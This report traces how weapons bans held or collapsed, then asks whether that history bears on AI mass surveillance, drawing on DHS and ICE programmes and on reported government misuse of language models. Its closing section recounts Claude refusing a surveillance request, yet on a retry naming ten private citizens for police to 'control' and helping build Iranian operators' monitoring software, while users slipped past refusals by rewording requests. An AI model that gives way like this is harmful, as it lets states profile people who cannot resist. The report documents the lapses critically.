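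Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, written with Harvard's human rights clinic, presents the protocol as a model for banning fully autonomous weapons before they exist. Crootof, a law professor, thinks the laser ban worked for reasons that do not apply to autonomous weapons. The ban is narrow, covering only lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently. Armies may still use lasers to kill, to dazzle people temporarily, as American forces did in Iraq, and to aim, even if this blinds somebody by accident. States therefore gave up little and knew exactly what they were giving up.

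Crootof combined her own study of past bans with one by another lawyer, Sean Watts, and listed twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. For example, it helps if the weapon works poorly, armies can reach the same goal by other means, no army already depends on the weapon, the ban's scope is clear, and outsiders can detect violations. She finds that only one of the twelve, a public campaign, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons. These weapons can react faster than any person and go where soldiers would die. Armies already use some of them, and nobody can tell by looking whether a human or a program chose the target. Earlier that year, in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) had also complained that no one had offered a coherent legal definition of autonomy in weapons.

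Human Rights Watch had conceded that blinding lasers would not have transformed war and that autonomous weapons might, but it concluded that this made an early ban more urgent. Both sides can be right, because the weapons that most need a ban may be the ones that states are least willing to give up. Crootof still sees a role for law. She thinks states will often regulate weapons that they will not ban, and she recommends a broad treaty that negotiators could extend topic by topic.

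A writer in Just Security also objects that a law aimed at one technology rests on assumptions that can stop being true. Supporters of the laser ban had argued that blindness, unlike many wounds, is permanent and that no prosthetic can replace sight. Medical advances may eventually change that, which would make it even harder to justify treating blinding as worse than killing.

### Conditions the three cases share

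| Prohibition | Early objectors | States formally bound | Main enforcement | After the capability spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Russia and other states at The Hague, 1899 | 193, under the 1993 convention | Fear of reply in kind, inspections, sanctions, occasional air strikes | Mostly held; Iraq and Syria broke it heavily |
| Nuclear weapons | Some of the bomb's own scientists, 1945 | More than 70, under a 2017 treaty that no nuclear-armed state has joined | Deterrence, expected blame, leaders' own reluctance | No use in war since 1945, with nine nuclear-armed states |
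| Blinding lasers | Sweden, in the 1980s | About 110, under the 1995 protocol | Public criticism; armies have little reason to cheat | No known use in war as a permanently blinding weapon |

The number of signatories is a poor guide to how well a prohibition held. The 1899 declaration had most of Europe behind it but did not prevent the gas attack at Ypres, while the norm against using nuclear weapons held for decades without a treaty. The turning points came when a government that had the weapon, or could soon have had it, accepted a limit on itself. The United States did so in all three cases, through Hughes in 1922, Truman after 1945 and the Pentagon in 1995. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state in this role a critical state. However, American leaders often took decades to ratify what they had helped to start.

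Crootof's conditions fit the lasers well, but nuclear and chemical weapons less well. Nuclear weapons fail several of the conditions because they are effective, they were new in 1945, and American war plans have depended on them since the late 1940s. But a nuclear explosion could hardly be hidden, and a sarin attack leaves traces in soil and blood that inspectors can test. If visibility matters more than military usefulness, taboos are harder to maintain against secret practices than against powerful ones. Three examples are too few to be sure of this.

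All three prohibitions also draw a simple line. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that two enemies can settle on "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would leave them to work out how much, where and against whom. For the same reason, the nuclear norm covers even a tiny warhead fired at a ship far from any city, which might kill fewer civilians than an ordinary air raid. In 1991 a few American writers argued for very small, accurate nuclear weapons on the ground that they would kill fewer civilians. They may have been right about a single strike, but a rule that allowed it would have left every later government to decide how small was small enough. Anthropic's limit similarly leaves open how many people make surveillance "mass".

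## Why did other weapons bans collapse?

A simple rule does not save a ban if armies badly want what it forbids. Church leaders, diplomats and protesters tried to ban crossbows, bombs from the air, submarine attacks without warning and the bombing of cities. Within about a decade of each attempt, armies were routinely using the weapon or tactic anyway. The newer treaties against landmines and cluster munitions have lasted longer, but in 2025 they began to lose members that fear a war with Russia.

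### Crossbows and balloons

In April 1139 a church council under Pope Innocent II forbade crossbowmen and archers to practise their "murderous art" against Christians, on pain of excommunication. A crossbow holds its string drawn until the shooter pulls a trigger, so a townsman with a few weeks' practice could kill a knight who had trained since boyhood. Some historians think the council was banning shooting contests rather than use in war, which would make this less of a weapons ban than people usually suppose.

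Christian armies seem never to have stopped using crossbows, so nobody can name a first breach of the ban. Richard I of England relied on them heavily and died of a crossbow wound in 1199. Church lawyers kept the rule, but some took it to allow crossbows in a just war, and nearly every ruler believed his war was just. King John promised in Magna Carta in 1215 to send foreign crossbowmen home, but his barons were objecting to the foreigners, not the crossbows. Pope Gregory IX still included the ban in his collection of church law in 1234, though by then it restrained no one.

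The delegates who outlawed gas shells at The Hague in 1899 also agreed not to drop explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". Russia wanted a permanent ban, but an American delegate, Captain William Crozier, persuaded the others to limit it to five years. He in effect proposed to ban the weapon only while it was useless, arguing that balloons drifted with the wind, so their bombs would fall on bystanders, but that a steerable craft might one day strike the decisive point of a battlefield and shorten the war.

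By the time the ban lapsed, the Wright brothers had flown and Count Zeppelin was building airships. A second Hague conference renewed the ban in 1907, but France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign. Italy therefore broke no promise on 1 November 1911, when an Italian pilot, Giulio Gavotti, dropped four small bombs by hand on Ottoman camps in Libya. The renewal also applied only if every country in a war had accepted it, so it bound nobody in the First World War. German airships bombed Belgian cities within weeks of the war's start. The renewal was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met, so it formally still binds Britain and the United States.

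### Submarine attacks without warning

The rule on submarines had much wider support. In the First World War, German submarines sank merchant ships without warning, a major reason the United States joined the war in 1917. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 forbade this, and a protocol of November 1936 repeated the rule so that more states could join. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if land or another ship was close enough to keep the people in them safe in the current weather. Nearly fifty states, including Germany, had accepted the rule by 1939.

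The rule took away most of what made a submarine useful. A submarine had no room for a captured crew, and once it surfaced to give a warning, even a small gun could sink it.

Germany first broke the rule on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, when the submarine U-30 torpedoed the liner *Athenia* and killed more than a hundred people. Hitler had ordered his submarines to obey the protocol, and the captain apparently mistook the liner for an armed ship. Germany denied any involvement, altered the submarine's log and accused Churchill of arranging the sinking. Over the following months it removed the limits on its submarines one area at a time, arguing that Britain had armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio. On 17 August 1940, less than four years after the protocol, Germany openly declared that it would sink any ship in a zone around Britain.

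In September 1941, after a German submarine fired on an American destroyer, President Roosevelt called the attack piracy. But on 7 December, a few hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the head of the US Navy, Admiral Harold Stark, ordered "unrestricted air and submarine warfare" against Japan. Naval planners had been considering this for months because Japan depended on imported oil and food. American submarines sank more than a thousand Japanese merchant ships. The Navy did not announce the order at the time. After the war, Admiral Chester Nimitz justified it as a response to Japan's attacks without warning.

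Nimitz gave this explanation during the Nuremberg trials at the request of the lawyer for Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines. The judges found that Dönitz had broken the protocol, but they did not base his sentence on those breaches because Britain and the United States had used similar tactics. The protocol is still formally in force.

### The bombing of cities

People who protested against the bombing of cities in the 1930s had no treaty to cite. Lawyers had drafted rules at The Hague in 1923 that forbade bombing to terrorise civilians, but governments never adopted them. At the Geneva disarmament conference in 1933, Britain proposed banning all bombing except for "police purposes" in remote regions, because its own air force was bombing villages in Iraq and on India's north-west frontier.

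Public feeling against bombing civilians was still strong. When German and Italian aircraft destroyed the Basque town of Guernica in April 1937, General Franco's side denied it and claimed the defenders had burned the town. In September 1938 the League of Nations Assembly resolved unanimously that intentionally bombing civilians was illegal. A year later, on the day Germany invaded Poland, Roosevelt asked the warring governments to promise not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany agreed, provided their enemies did the same. Within weeks Germany had bombed Warsaw, which it said was a defended city.

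Each side then used the other's attacks to justify escalating its own. Germany bombed Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, and the next day Britain's war cabinet allowed its bombers to attack industry in the Ruhr. In August some German crews dropped bombs on London, probably by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin, Hitler promised to erase British cities, and the Blitz began on 7 September.

British bombers also could not hit their targets as accurately as their government claimed. In August 1941 the Butt Report, an official study of bombing photographs, found that only one in three crews who thought they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Rather than stop, Bomber Command chose a target it could hit. A directive of 14 February 1942 told it to concentrate on the morale of enemy civilians, particularly industrial workers. In July 1943 its raids on Hamburg killed about 37,000 people.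 American bombers burned Tokyo in March 1945, killing perhaps 100,000 people in one night.

The British government never publicly admitted the policy while it was in force. Ministers told Parliament that the bombers were aiming at military targets. Arthur Harris, head of Bomber Command, found this dishonest and in October 1943 urged the Air Ministry to say plainly that the aim was to destroy German cities and kill German workers. The ministry declined, expecting objections. A few people, such as Bishop George Bell in the House of Lords, did object.

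The British directive came about three and a half years after the League's resolution. But the rule later returned in stricter form. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids armies to attack civilians or to treat a whole city as one target because it contains several military targets.

### How campaigners won the landmine ban

An anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or touches a wire. It harms soldiers and farmers alike, and remains dangerous after the war is over. By the mid-1990s, UN talks had produced only modest limits on mines, because any change needed the agreement of every state, including the heaviest users. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines wanted a complete ban.

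In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference of 50 states in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Canada worked closely with the campaigners, gathered small and middle-sized powers that already agreed with one another, and avoided the UN's consensus rule. The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 1997, and 122 countries signed the treaty on 3 and 4 December.

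Members of the Mine Ban Treaty promised "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and they could not attach reservations. Since then, 94 countries have destroyed their stockpiles, totaling more than 55 million mines. Some countries, including the United States, largely conformed without joining. The United States said it needed mines to defend South Korea, but *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that it used them only once after the treaty came into force, in Afghanistan in 2002, produced no new ones, and spent more than any other country on clearing them.

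Members occasionally broke the treaty. Yemen's government admitted in 2013 that its forces had violated the ban two years earlier and promised to investigate, which is roughly how a government behaves when it accepts a rule.

### Russia's neighbours leave

Russia never joined the treaty, and it has laid vast numbers of mines in Ukraine. In 2023 those mines helped stop Ukraine's summer offensive. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), a brief for an Estonian think tank, describes a Russian line more than 800 km long, with dense minefields and several layers of trenches and obstacles. The mines slowed the attackers and pushed them into positions where artillery and drones could hit them. Countries that expected to defend flat ground against the same army concluded that they would need mines too.

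On 18 March 2025 the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Polish Ministry of National Defence, 2025) recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. The ministers wrote that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". They promised to go on protecting civilians under the laws of war. Finland's prime minister also backed leaving in April. The three Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

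They were in a hurry partly because of the treaty's exit rules. A member can leave six months after giving notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it must stay until the war is over. Ukraine was already at war, so it could not leave until the war ended. In 2024 it was still telling other members that it would destroy its Soviet-era mines, but in July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty, which has no clause for suspension. Ukraine argued that nobody could have foreseen the invasion when it joined. Delval and Rogers find this argument hard to sustain, since the purpose of the treaty is to restrain armies in war.

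The other members protested mildly. At their annual meeting in December 2025, they expressed "regret" over the five exits and rejected Ukraine's suspension. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the text was too weak. Canada was in an awkward position because it leads the NATO force in Latvia. It regretted the withdrawals and blamed Russia for them.

By early December 2026, every country that had left the land mine treaty bordered Russia, though Norway, which also borders Russia, had stayed. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined, and the treaty had 162 members, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Lebanon joined despite its recent war with Israel, so a dangerous neighbour does not by itself determine whether a country accepts the ban.

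There are signs of erosion outside the membership, though. In December 2025 Hegseth withdrew the stricter American policy of 2022. His memo lets American commanders use mines anywhere in the world if they are "non-persistent", meaning designed to stop working after a time. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines. Campaigners found that North Korea and Iran, as well as Russia, Ukraine and Myanmar, used mines in 2025 and 2026. The Baltic states say they would lay anti-personnel mines only if fighting began, so their leaving the treaty has not yet led to any injuries. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or wounded 6,929 people in 2025, about 84 percent of them civilians.

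### Lithuania and cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters many smaller bombs, some of which fail to explode and remain on the ground like mines. Countries banned them by treaty in 2008, again without Russia, China or the United States. Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty when its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, twelve days before the joint statement on mines. The International Committee of the Red Cross said that no state had ever before withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty.

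At least 47 countries condemned Lithuania's decision to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). The Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) said the decision had already encouraged withdrawals from the landmine treaty, and warned of a "domino effect". The timing is consistent with this, but all these governments were responding to the same Russian invasion and might have left anyway. A paper for the convention's 2026 review conference (2026) listed the exit among the treaty's challenges but described it neutrally, as Lithuania "exercising its national sovereignty".

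No other member has left the cluster munitions treaty since Lithuania did. Arms Control Today's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* reported that Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, was considering leaving too, but Poland had never joined. Vanuatu joined in September 2025, bringing the membership to 112, and Mine Action Canada (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since it joined, although an attack in Mali still needs investigating. Outside the treaty, however, Iran fired cluster munitions at Israel repeatedly in 2026, Thailand used them against Cambodia in 2025, and the Pentagon has contracted with Israel to make them. The United States sent them to Ukraine at least seven times between July 2023 and October 2024.

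### What wears a norm down

Research on how norms die is newer than research on how they start, and researchers disagree about why they do. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn emphasize conduct. In *Why Some Norms Disappear* (2012), they argue that a norm starts to erode when someone breaks it and nobody punishes the breach, which invites others to do the same. They consider the norm gone once people no longer describe the new practice as a breach. Their examples include the rules against mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare.

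Panke and Petersohn later studied six cases to learn why some challenges abolish a norm while others only limit it (*Norm challenges and norm death*, 2016). They found that challengers attack a norm by breaking it when it is not part of a system of international negotiation. This fits the submarine rule, which had no regular meeting where Germany or the United States might have argued for a change. The landmine treaty has annual meetings and an exit clause, and five of the six governments that wanted to be free of its limits used the clause to leave.

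Ryder McKeown focused on what people say about a norm. He thought that it weakens whenever somebody challenges it in public, even if its defenders restore most of its strength. His 2009 article on what he called the slow death of the torture norm is about the United States after the attacks of September 2001. In August 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised in a memo that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. CIA interrogators then waterboarded prisoners, making them feel that they were drowning. The administration withdrew the memo after it leaked in 2004, and President Bush said in 2005 that "we do not torture".

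Later events support both McKeown and his critics. President Obama limited interrogators to the methods in the Army's manual in 2009, and Congress put that limit into law in 2015. But in 2016 Donald Trump campaigned on bringing back waterboarding and "a hell of a lot worse", which no major candidate would have said in 2000. As president, he deferred to his defence secretary, James Mattis, who disagreed.

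Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, think McKeown's rule is too simple because it matters what people are arguing about. People may dispute how a norm applies, such as whether it covers a certain situation or what it requires there. Nobody who writes a rule can foresee every case, so these disputes are normal and usually make the rule more exact. People may also dispute whether the norm deserves obedience at all. If that kind of dispute becomes constant, breaches spread, people stop calling them breaches, and the norm decays. In their whaling example, governments went from arguing about how the ban applied to arguing about whether it was right. Japan first called its hunts scientific research, which the rules allowed. In 2019, after the paper was published, it left the whaling commission and resumed commercial hunting.

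On this account, an American breach of the torture ban might strengthen the ban if other governments condemn the breach or if the Americans claim only a narrow exception. The 2002 memo shows the limits of this account. Its lawyers accepted that torture was forbidden and argued only about the meaning of the word, but under their definition an interrogator could do nearly anything. Medieval lawyers weakened the crossbow ban in a similar way when they allowed the weapon in a just war, and a narrow definition of "surveillance" could do the same to limits in AI contracts. A dispute about how a norm applies strengthens the norm only if someone with authority settles it in a way that still forbids something.

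Others doubt that norms often die. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, re-examined four supposed deaths, including those of the torture and submarine norms, and argue that people had modified or replaced these norms. They think compliance is a poor measure of whether a norm is alive, because a norm belongs to a larger structure of rules and can recover after long periods of breach. The rule against bombing cities supports their view, since it came back in 1977. However, they count a norm as alive if it exists in any form, so a norm can pass their test without protecting people, as the submarine norm failed to protect sailors on Japanese freighters in 1943.

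### Breaches that governments denied and breaches that they defended

| Prohibition | First breach or exit | What the government said | Time to collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbows, 1139 | None identifiable | Lawyers: allowed in a just war | Probably never observed |
| Bombs from balloons, 1899, renewed 1907 | Italy in Libya, 1911 | Openly defended; Italy had not signed the renewal | 4 years after renewal |
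| Submarine attacks without warning, 1930 and 1936 | Germany, *Athenia*, 1939 | Denied at first, later defended as a response to the enemy | Under 4 years for Germany, 5 for the United States |
| Bombing of cities, League resolution of 1938 | Germany in Poland, 1939 | Defended as reprisal or as attacks on defended cities; Britain denied its area bombing | About 3½ years to the British directive |
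| Landmines, 1997 | Yemen's breach, 2011; first exits, 2025 | Yemen admitted a violation; the five leavers openly defended their exits | Has not collapsed |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Lithuania's exit, 2025 | Openly defended | Has not collapsed |

Governments lied about breaking the submarine and bombing rules, which shows that they expected blame. Germany lied about sinking the *Athenia*, Franco lied about bombing Guernica, and British ministers misled Parliament for years about bombing German cities. The forbidden practices still became routine, so a government's embarrassment about breaking a norm is poor evidence that the norm will hold if breaking it is winning the war.

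Excuses did as much harm as open defiance. A government that calls its attack a reprisal accepts the rule and says that the enemy broke it first. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, this is a dispute about application, which should be harmless. But between 1939 and 1942 it was the main way both rules failed, because each reprisal gave the other side grounds for the next. Panke and Petersohn explain these cases better, since nobody could punish either side except by retaliating in kind. Such retaliation had helped to protect the ban on gas, but it sped up the bombing of cities.

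Governments' wartime denials that they were targeting civilians may have helped later. Harris would have argued that killing civilians was right if the Air Ministry had let him. But no government spent the war making that argument, so the diplomats of 1977 did not have to defeat it.

The landmine exits are the opposite case, because governments openly defended a step that broke no rule. They gave notice, explained their reasons as the treaty requires, and waited six months. The rule stayed intact for the remaining members, who could still say that Ukraine was in breach, and did. By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's standard, it is a good sign that members still describe breaches as breaches. Someone who agrees with McKeown will answer that five respectable democracies have said in public that the ban does not suit a country in real danger, and that other governments will remember this when they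 feel threatened.

The five governments said that their own situation had changed, not that landmines were acceptable everywhere. Under a looser treaty they might have claimed an exception and stayed, but a rule of "never under any circumstances" allowed none. Such a rule is hard to reinterpret quietly, as happened with the bans on crossbows and torture, but it also means that a frightened member has to obey, break its word or leave.

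## Does the weapons comparison carry over to surveillance?

Governments have kept to limits on weapons mainly when they gave up little by doing so and could tell whether their enemies were doing the same. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian law to the cluster munitions treaty. They concluded that success depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its horror, and on practical matters such as whether the rule is clear, whether armies can obey it, whether others can check that they do, and how few countries have to agree.

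The table tests AI mass surveillance of a country's own population on seven features that went with durability in the weapons cases.

| Feature | Where it helped | Does AI surveillance have it? | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear line | "No gas" | Mostly not | Almost everyone rejects "mass surveillance", but they disagree about whether purchased records and incidental collection count. |
| Visible breaches | Nuclear weapons | Rarely | A query on a government computer leaves nothing for an outsider to see, so the public depends on leaks, lawsuits and purchasing records. |
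| Fear of retaliation in kind | Gas in Europe, 1939–45 | No | The people under surveillance cannot monitor the government in return. |
| Low military value | Blinding lasers | No | Language models can turn records that nobody had time to read into usable profiles. |
| Early agreement | Blinding lasers | Partly | Human rights treaties protected privacy long before AI, but several governments had language models doing this work before they had agreed on any limit to it. |
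| Outside verification | Chemical weapons, under the 1993 convention | No | No independent inspectors visit classified networks. |
| Stigma | Gas and nuclear weapons | Partly | Agencies deny "mass surveillance" under that name but openly defend buying data and reading public posts. |

Surveillance is a worse candidate for a lasting norm than gas or blinding lasers on almost every feature in the table. But some of these features matter mainly between enemies, and a norm about how a government treats its own people may depend on other things.

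### People who cannot retaliate

Scharre and Lamberth think that fear of reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war. They point out that Bashar al-Assad could gas his own people without fearing reprisal. The targets of domestic surveillance cannot retaliate in kind either.

Elections are a partial substitute. A party that expects to lose power one day has a reason not to build a system that its opponents will inherit. This incentive protects politicians and their supporters better than it protects immigrants or small protest movements, who will not control the system after any election.

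Torture may be a closer comparison than gas. Like surveillance, it is done in secret to people who cannot respond in kind, and in both cases government lawyers have narrowed the definition of what is forbidden. Even so, the American ban on torture regained some of its force after the 2002 memo leaked. Scharre and Lamberth accept that a state's own sense of what is appropriate can restrain it in this way.

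*Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a paper on the global governance of AI, says that human rights norms took hold in the twentieth century largely because governments deliberately began with commitments that many could join, even if they were shallow. If so, the hollow agreement of 2026 against "mass surveillance" could be a normal first stage. However, governments can evidently stay at that stage for a long time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights forbade arbitrary interference with privacy in 1948, yet the bulk collection of phone records began more than fifty years later.

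### One model for every task

A government can destroy its gas shells and keep its artillery, but it can't keep AI without keeping the capacity for AI surveillance, because a model that can summarise fuel deliveries can also summarise a person's file. Scharre and Lamberth write that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas", and compare it to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. They add that states of that period banned particular industrial products, such as exploding bullets, so a rule against one use of AI is possible in principle.

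In Scharre and Lamberth's history of arms control, complete bans on a weapon mostly held, while rules that allowed it for some purposes and forbade it for others, as with submarines and bombers, collapsed in war. A limit on surveillance has to be a rule about purpose, so this history is not encouraging. But Scharre and Lamberth think complicated rules stand a better chance in peacetime, which is when much domestic surveillance happens.

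A rule about purpose is easier to apply when the purpose can be seen in the object. The laser protocol covers weapons "specifically designed" to blind, and an engineer can often tell from examining a laser whether it fits that description. OpenAI's clause on "intentional" surveillance is harder to apply because it depends on what an analyst meant by a request, which may not be clear from the request itself.

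The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), has had to draw such lines in its public inventory of AI uses. For 2025 it rated 35 law enforcement uses as "high impact", according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The rating means the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. One of these uses is a border agency tool that searches social media for security risks. DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* (2025), the inventory entry for the tool, says that an officer reviews the tool's findings and never acts solely on them.

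DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* (2025) gives the opposite rating, "not high-impact", to a language model that summarises tips from the public and helps staff find the urgent ones. If a neighbour reports that the Phoenix secretary is hiding someone from immigration officers, DHS can fairly say that the software only summarised and sorted the tip, but a critic can fairly reply that the summary influences whose door the officers knock on first. According to FedScoop, the tool uses ordinary commercial models that have not been trained on agency data, so there is no special surveillance model to ban.

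### Checking a classified network

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, shows how little outsiders can learn about intelligence agencies' use of AI. The campaign group's researchers had to piece it together from leaked documents, cryptic procurement notices and the boasts of agency chiefs. They concluded that the agencies work almost entirely in secret, and that Britain exempts its own agencies from many of the AI rules that bind other public bodies.

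Scharre and Lamberth consider four ways to verify limits on military AI, and none of them suits surveillance on a classified network. Inspectors could examine the software, but a government can update it after they leave. States could restrict features visible from outside, such as a drone's size, but a database search has none. They could regulate how machines behave in public, as they might for uncrewed ships, but a search happens out of sight. They could control advanced chips, which might limit who trains the largest models but would do little to stop an agency from running a smaller one.

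Examining the software would not reveal much about surveillance, because a model that has profiled the Phoenix secretary may be identical to one that has only read fuel reports. An inspector would need the log of requests and a list of the databases the model could read.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with earlier arms control, notes that the chemical weapons treaty lets inspectors visit declared plants, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a parallel with AI systems. Without verification, the Soviet Union was able to join the convention and secretly enlarge its biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992.

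A limit on domestic surveillance has an advantage over these treaties because it needs no foreign inspectors. States resist inspections partly because a rival might learn their weaknesses. A judge, an inspector general or a congressional committee with security clearances could read the logs, and the risk scores that Claude Gov gave to prompts, without revealing anything to a rival.

But cleared overseers often cannot tell the public what they find. In 2013, Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, questioned James Clapper about the NSA. Wyden already knew that Clapper's answer was false, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so.

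### A practice older than AI

State surveillance is older than AI (*From Democracies to Autocracies*, 2026). Sabin (2026) reports in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, thinks AI makes surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

Negotiators banned blinding lasers before armies depended on them, but surveillance agencies already have the databases, staff and suppliers. *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications* (Gibbons-Shapiro, 2026) reports that DHS has paid Palantir more than $113 million to build "dashboards" on individuals from sources such as tax records and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The government had previously kept these records apart. Supporters of a norm against such profiles would have to persuade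 agencies to separate the data they have already combined and to stop combining more.

Surveillance programmes can be rolled back, as Congress showed when it ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015. But that programme was easier to give up than most. In January 2014 a federal watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, reported that it had found no terrorist threat to the United States where the phone records had made a concrete difference to the investigation. AI models that can search and connect such records may make the next collection more useful, and therefore harder to end. If they do, campaigners will be trying to stigmatise the practice while its value is rising, which is roughly what happened with aerial bombing.

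### Leaks, courts and denials

The United States has restraints that no weapons treaty provides, including a constitution that protects speech and forbids unreasonable searches, judges who can enforce it, and a free press. All of them came into play in the first days of December 2026. The Christian Science Monitor and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published documents showing that ICE planned to watch "all social media activities" in real time. ICE had sought contractors to write daily reports on "negative references to ICE", according to *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026). *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the contractors could also build profiles that include people's locations and deleted messages.

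ICE says it is looking for threats that could disrupt its lawful work. An agency has good reason to look for people who may attack its officers, but a daily digest of criticism goes well beyond that. Krištopaitytė (2026) reports in *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* that the programme already faces a free speech lawsuit under the First Amendment, and that users can opt out by not posting, according to one of the documents.

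Earlier exposures brought scrutiny but did not end the surveillance. The news site 404 Media revealed Mobile Fortify, an app that lets immigration agents identify people from their faces or fingerprints. The app draws on more than 200 million images, according to the American Immigration Council's *Mission Creep*. Democratic lawmakers objected, and DHS later included the app in its public inventory. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* reports that the inventory published in January 2026 lists more than 200 uses of AI, almost 40 percent more than six months before. By publishing the list, DHS accepts some accountability, but the list's length doesn't suggest much restraint.

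Courts can restrain an agency only if it obeys them. Tech Policy Press quotes a judge who thought ICE had probably disobeyed more court orders that January than some federal agencies have in their whole history. Trade unions have also sued over the alleged monitoring of what foreign nationals say online, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*.

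Officials' denials are some of the best evidence that a norm exists. An April letter from Rep. Goldman's office (2026) cites reports that federal agents used face recognition and large-scale data tools on people not suspected of wrongdoing. The letter notes that Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, and Todd Lyons, the acting head of ICE, had both told Congress that the department kept no database of such people. By the second of the five tests at the start of this report, such a denial implies that officials expect blame for keeping files on innocent citizens. They do not seem to expect it for reading public posts, which ICE defends openly. But as with Britain's wartime bombing, a denial does not show that the norm restrains anyone.

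AI may also make leaks rarer. The Army's Vietnam-era surveillance programme became public in 1970 because Christopher Pyle, a former Army captain, wrote an article about it. If one office with a language model can replace the programme's 1,500 agents, far fewer people will be able to object.

### How far it has spread

The standard early count of countries using AI for surveillance is now dated, since it came out three years before ChatGPT. The newsletter article *Watching the Watchers* reports that Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, found at least 75 of 176 countries using AI for surveillance, with tools such as face recognition.

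*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) uses trade data to find out who buys surveillance AI. China exports far more of it than other countries. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import it, particularly from China, and especially after unrest at home. An earlier version of the study found no such tilt towards autocracies in AI imports from the United States or in China's exports of other advanced technologies.

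These imports coincide with a wider decline in the buyers' political institutions. The technology may not have caused the decline, since a government that is already turning authoritarian has more reason to buy it. Either way, governments want these systems most when they fear their own citizens, so a limit will be hardest to keep after a wave of protests or an attack. The landmine treaty similarly began to lose members once Russia's neighbours became frightened.

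Evidence of governments using language models for this is more recent. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) described banning users, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who had asked ChatGPT for help with proposals. One was for a tool to scan social media for political and religious content, and another was for a system to warn of travel by Uyghurs whom the police considered high-risk. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used either system. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (June 2026) reported more requests for help designing social media monitoring systems, from accounts that probably originated in China.

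By September the evidence included systems already in use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese religious affairs unit that once needed many teams of analysts and is now a single office producing thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. A Chinese state security bureau had written its staff a manual on using AI. In Iran, a unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts. Anthropic can see only its own users, so these cases are better evidence of what governments can do with language models than of how many are doing it.

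The Malian case is the closest to what critics of the Pentagon fear. One consultant, probably based in the capital, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. A language model on the platform can write a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had removed the prompt for a warrant. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform kept running because it used other models on local machines. Klein told Sabin that other operators had also moved to open-source models once Anthropic's safeguards became too inconvenient.

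Claude's trained refusals did not stop all of this. In one of the Chinese cases, Claude declined a request, but when the user tried again, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to "control". Claude openly refused to profile people for the Iranian operators, but it helped write much of their surveillance software. These users often got around the training by rewording a request or asking for software to do the same task.

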